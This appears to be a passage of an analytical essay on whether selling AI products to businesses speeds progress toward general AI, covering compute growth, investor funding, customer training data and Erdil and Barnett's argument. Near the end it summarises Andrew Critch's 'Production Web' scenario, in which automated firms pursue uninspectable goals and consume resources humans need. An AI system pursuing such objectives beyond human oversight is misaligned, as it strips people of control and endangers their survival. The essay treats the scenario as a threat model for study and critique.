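Fourfold growth is realistic. Anthropic spent four times as much on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 as a year before, and its computing power probably grew even faster, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The last row shows roughly what would happen to a laboratory that lost every business customer, if businesses provided 80% of its revenue and revenue paid for all its computing. All sales of AI to businesses together may therefore bring general AI forward by a year or more, while any one product brings it forward by weeks.

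The estimate assumes that a given level of capability always takes the same amount of computing power, but researchers also find better methods. If these quadrupled what a laboratory got out of each chip every year, its effective computing power would grow sixteenfold a year and the delay would halve to two weeks. The delay wouldn't fall quite that far, because finding better methods takes experiments, and the laboratory could run fewer of those too.

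The calculation also assumes that the loss doesn't affect growth. Suppose instead that computing power grew 3.6-fold a year without the assistant and fourfold with it. Without the assistant, the laboratory would reach 64 times its present computing power in 3.25 years instead of 3, and it would fall further behind every year.

If half of the assistant's customers bought the laboratory's ordinary chatbot instead, the loss would fall to 5% and the delay to about two weeks. If a rival laboratory is only ten days behind the leader, the world's most capable model arrives at most ten days late, however long the leader is delayed. The rival might also buy the chips that the leader could no longer afford. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there are plenty of other buyers.

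### When investors pay for the future

The four-week figure rests on the assumption that a laboratory buys computing power out of current sales, but OpenAI has never worked that way. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Even in the third quarter of 2026, its revenue covered only about half of its operating costs.

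Anthropic has relied on its customers more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it. Adding the first half of 2026 to the yearly figures in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives total revenue of about $21 billion since the start of 2023. By this rough estimate, customers have paid for about two-thirds of Anthropic's spending.

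Investors can soften the loss of a product or make it much worse. Suppose a laboratory's customers pay for 40% of its computing power and its investors pay for the rest. A management assistant that brings in a quarter of the revenue then pays for 10% of the computing power. If the assistant fails, how much the laboratory's progress is delayed depends on what investors thought they were funding.

| What investors do | Computing power lost | Delay at fourfold growth |
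|---|---|---|
| Replace the lost revenue, because they are betting on the general model | None | None |
| Go on paying the same amount | 10% | 4 weeks |
| Halve their contribution, because they expected the assistant to become half of the business | 40% | 19 weeks |

On this view, even a product with no sales can affect a laboratory's progress. If investors expected the product to provide a quarter of future revenue, and cut their funding by a quarter when it failed, the laboratory would lose 15% of its computing power and be delayed by six weeks.

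Investors are paying for expected revenue. Anthropic's sale of shares in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). That is more than 18 times its annual revenue, even at late October's rate of $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Rolfes calculated in June that an earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

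Lenders behave in a similar way. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power at the frontier. Institutions will lend against an AI laboratory's promise of long-term payments, at least if suppliers such as Google and the chipmaker Broadcom take on part of the risk. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of such payments, nearly all for computing, and must make many of them whether or not it uses the chips.

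If one product failed today, the computing power on order would still arrive, and there might be no delay for a year or two. The danger is a general loss of confidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that if he bought computing power expecting revenue to grow tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* similarly argues that the company can recoup its present commitments only if its annual revenue reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

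Some customers doubt the value of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". An AI manager that visibly saved ordinary firms money could advance general AI more by reassuring investors than through its own sales.

### What a laboratory can learn from its customers

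Customers also produce data. An assistant that runs an office move for three weeks leaves a record of every message, search and result. Such records are rare on the internet because people publish finished work but not the emails behind it. Customers' corrections are also useful for training. If a ward manager moves two nurses in a draft roster before approving it, a laboratory can use the two versions to train the next model to prefer the corrected one. Laboratories also pay experts to grade models' work, and professionals who grade it for their own purposes do this for free.

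The data have gaps. The corrected roster doesn't show that one of the nurses had just come back from maternity leave, so the model may learn the wrong lesson from it. A record is also harder to practise on than a simulation. A model can restart a simulation for every attempt, but it can't go back and send a real customer a different email. To use the record for that kind of training, someone first has to build a simulation from it.

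Automated work would supply plenty of training data. Mechanize's founders think that general training on work might take around 10,000 years' worth of tasks, or about 88 million hours. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year. If 100 employees at each customer delegated an hour of work every working day, they would reach that total in about 15 weeks.

Lack of permission is the main obstacle to laboratories training on their business customers' data. OpenAI and Anthropic promise these customers not to train models on their data unless they agree. The European Union's data protection law restricts companies from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. A law firm would need its clients' consent before handing over their documents, and a company that runs a downloadable model on its own servers may send no data back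 to the developer. OpenAI can use conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but its revenue is shifting towards businesses. Laboratories therefore tend to get the least data from the customers who bring in the most revenue.

Laboratories get around this by paying professionals to write tasks, as OpenAI did for GDPval, and by buying simulated companies. They can also use work from their own offices, which requires no customer's permission. Each OpenAI researcher's agents now do several days of work per day. All of it could become training data, though it would teach a model about software and experiments, not about running a hospital. Customers still influence training indirectly. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), says that their needs help guide research. If customers complain that a model handles invoices badly, the laboratory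 can learn from the complaints without training on any invoices. It remains uncertain how far practice on such work improves a model's other skills.

### Products that compete with research

Serving customers uses chips that researchers want. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has, and it runs all its chips as one shared pool. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* describes an "Inference Trap" (inference is running a finished model), in which the best model attracts a surge of users and its developer then has to ration access, raise prices or take computing power away from training.

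A product can therefore pay for chips and still slow research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power, 70 for research and 30 for customers, and income from a management assistant pays for 10 of them. If serving the assistant's users takes 3 units, dropping it would leave 90 units, 27 for customers and 63 for research. Research would lose 10%, as in the original estimate. If serving them takes 6 units, research would lose only 4 units, and general AI would arrive about two weeks later. But if the laboratory sells the assistant so cheaply that serving its users takes 12 units, dropping it would leave 72 units for research, and general AI would arrive about a week sooner.

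This was close to Anthropic's position in early 2025, when serving customers cost 88 cents for every dollar they paid. A year later, it cost 15 cents. Over the same period, the share of Anthropic's computing expenditure that went to training, research and internal use rose from 52% to at least 66%, so rapid sales growth did not crowd out research. Product work can also free up chips. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. In the imaginary laboratory, a 20% saving on the 30 units used to serve customers would free 6 units for research.

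Commercial pressure may have more effect on what researchers work on. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, and moved the chips to coding and business products. It is too early to know whether that will speed up general AI, since coding agents help with research, or slow it down, since generating video might have taught models how objects and people behave. Anthropic's early focus on coding has influenced what its models do well. If rostering earned as much as coding, laboratories would presumably assign some of their best people to it.

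Many firms that sell AI management tools don't train models. They rent a frontier model and build software around it, and little of their income reaches research. Suppose such a firm charges a hotel $100 a month and pays Anthropic $30 of that to use Claude. At the 2026 ratio, Anthropic would spend about $11 of the $30 on computing for training, research and internal use. That $11 is additional only if the hotel would not otherwise have subscribed to Claude or a rival. If the firm uses a free downloadable model, the model's developer earns nothing from the sale. The firm's engineers may build a very good rostering tool, but their work will do little to improve the next frontier model.

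### Automating ordinary work or automating research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of Mechanize's founders, think AI will create more value by automating ordinary work than by automating research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argued against the leaders of the main laboratories, who expected AI to benefit the world mostly by speeding up science.

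Erdil and Barnett begin with economic history. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private firms, and adding publicly funded research brings the total to about 0.4, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of known techniques. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research. Erdil and Barnett conclude that anyone who wants to create the most value should automate whatever the economy now pays the most for.

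They also doubt that automating AI research would speed up AI dramatically by itself, because researchers need computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and a standard formula is

R = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, L is research labour and K is computing power, all equal to 1 at the start. Giving labour and computing equal weight is an assumption. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and equipment in American manufacturing, which makes p about −0.43. As the number of automated researchers grows without limit, Lᵖ shrinks to zero and R approaches 2^(0.7/0.3), or about 5, so unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make research only about five times faster. Nobody knows the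 value of σ for AI research, and if it is 1 or more, the speedup has no ceiling.

They also argue that research jobs take more than reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, but for only one of the five most important, which include handling toxic materials safely and directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job could already do most other jobs, so they expect waves of automation in ordinary work long before AI takes over research.

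Critics replied that AI research may be one of the easier jobs to automate. It requires no physical laboratory work and faces little regulation. AI companies understand the work and can train on years of their own records. Researchers' salaries are so high that replacing them saves money even if the AI is expensive to run. Mistakes matter less than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, though testing the bad ones uses scarce chips. Critics also argued that AI could improve chip design, which would ease the shortage that Erdil and Barnett's argument relies on.

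Some readers asked how automating offices could be worth more than curing every disease. One of the two replied that they were claiming automating research alone would raise economic output much less than automating labour broadly, not ranking technological progress below other goods. Progress itself depends on infrastructure, tools and supporting labour as well as research. This answers the economic objection, but it leaves open whether output is the right way to value a cure for cancer.

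Events since 2025 have given their argument mixed support. They pointed out that tools for automating code had not accelerated research much so far. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of its own AI. That weakens their evidence, although a doubling is well below the fivefold ceiling in the example. But the money has come from ordinary work, as they expected. The best-selling kind has been programming, which is also much of what an AI laboratory does, so the same product now serves customers and researchers.

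None of this shows that automating ordinary work makes AI more general. Erdil and Barnett's claim is about where the economic value will come from, and factories got enormous value from electricity without improving the science of electricity. Their argument supports the money route only because they also claim that progress will come mainly from building more computing infrastructure. Broad automation is the most plausible source of money for that. Their point about research jobs is also incomplete. As Ruth's hotel illustrates, a laboratory could reorganise research around what AI does well instead of waiting for an AI that can do everything a researcher does.

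### The same end in either order

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition might spread automation through an entire economy. He tells more than one version of this "Production Web" story, changing who gets automated first.

In one version, companies automate management. Researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language with planning, and companies turn it into assistants that study a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend decisions. Managers let the software direct their staff and settle some quarrels. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in construction, materials, property and utilities increasingly trade with one another, and one of them develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few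 years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these firms. The firms sell people cheap goods for a while, but they pursue objectives that nobody can inspect, and they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

The other version ends the same way, but engineers get the assistants first. Some firms use the assistants to write software that negotiates deals, and one of these firms later builds an assistant for managers that decides what the coding software should make next.

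In Critch's story, competitive pressure to produce favours firms that automate management and firms that automate engineering. He argues that the order makes no difference to the outcome as long as both eventually happen. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who get there whoever leads at different times, because anyone who wanders off will hurry to rejoin the others.

The argument depends mostly on that condition. Friends can change places easily, but one technology may be impossible until another exists. Simple software for managing workers is already widespread in American firms, but no assistant for engineers developed from it. Coding assistants came from language models, which developed separately. An economy that automated management with simple programs and redesigned jobs, as Ruth's owners did, could stop there for decades.

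Both versions also begin with researchers inventing a system that can already handle language, plans and, in one case, quarrels. Competition affects how firms use this general capability after it exists. The stories therefore give little reason to think that automating management would produce general AI in an economy that didn't already have something close to it.

The order also affects speed, because faster decisions save little time while people still do the rest of the work. Automated engineers can also improve AI from the start, but in the management-first version this happens only after one of the firms builds the engineering assistant. The real economy has so far been closer to the engineering-first version, since businesses were paying billions for AI that writes code while Luna was still losing track of its own attendance policy. Even if both versions lead to the same outcome, the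 faster one gives governments less time to intervene.

Competition between laboratories looks something like Critch's account. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that automating its own research is the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. He also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. But the pressure isn't absolute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. One company's delay fits Critch's story, in which a walker can stop to tie a shoelace and then catch up. An agreement among all the leading laboratories to slow down would be much better evidence against it.
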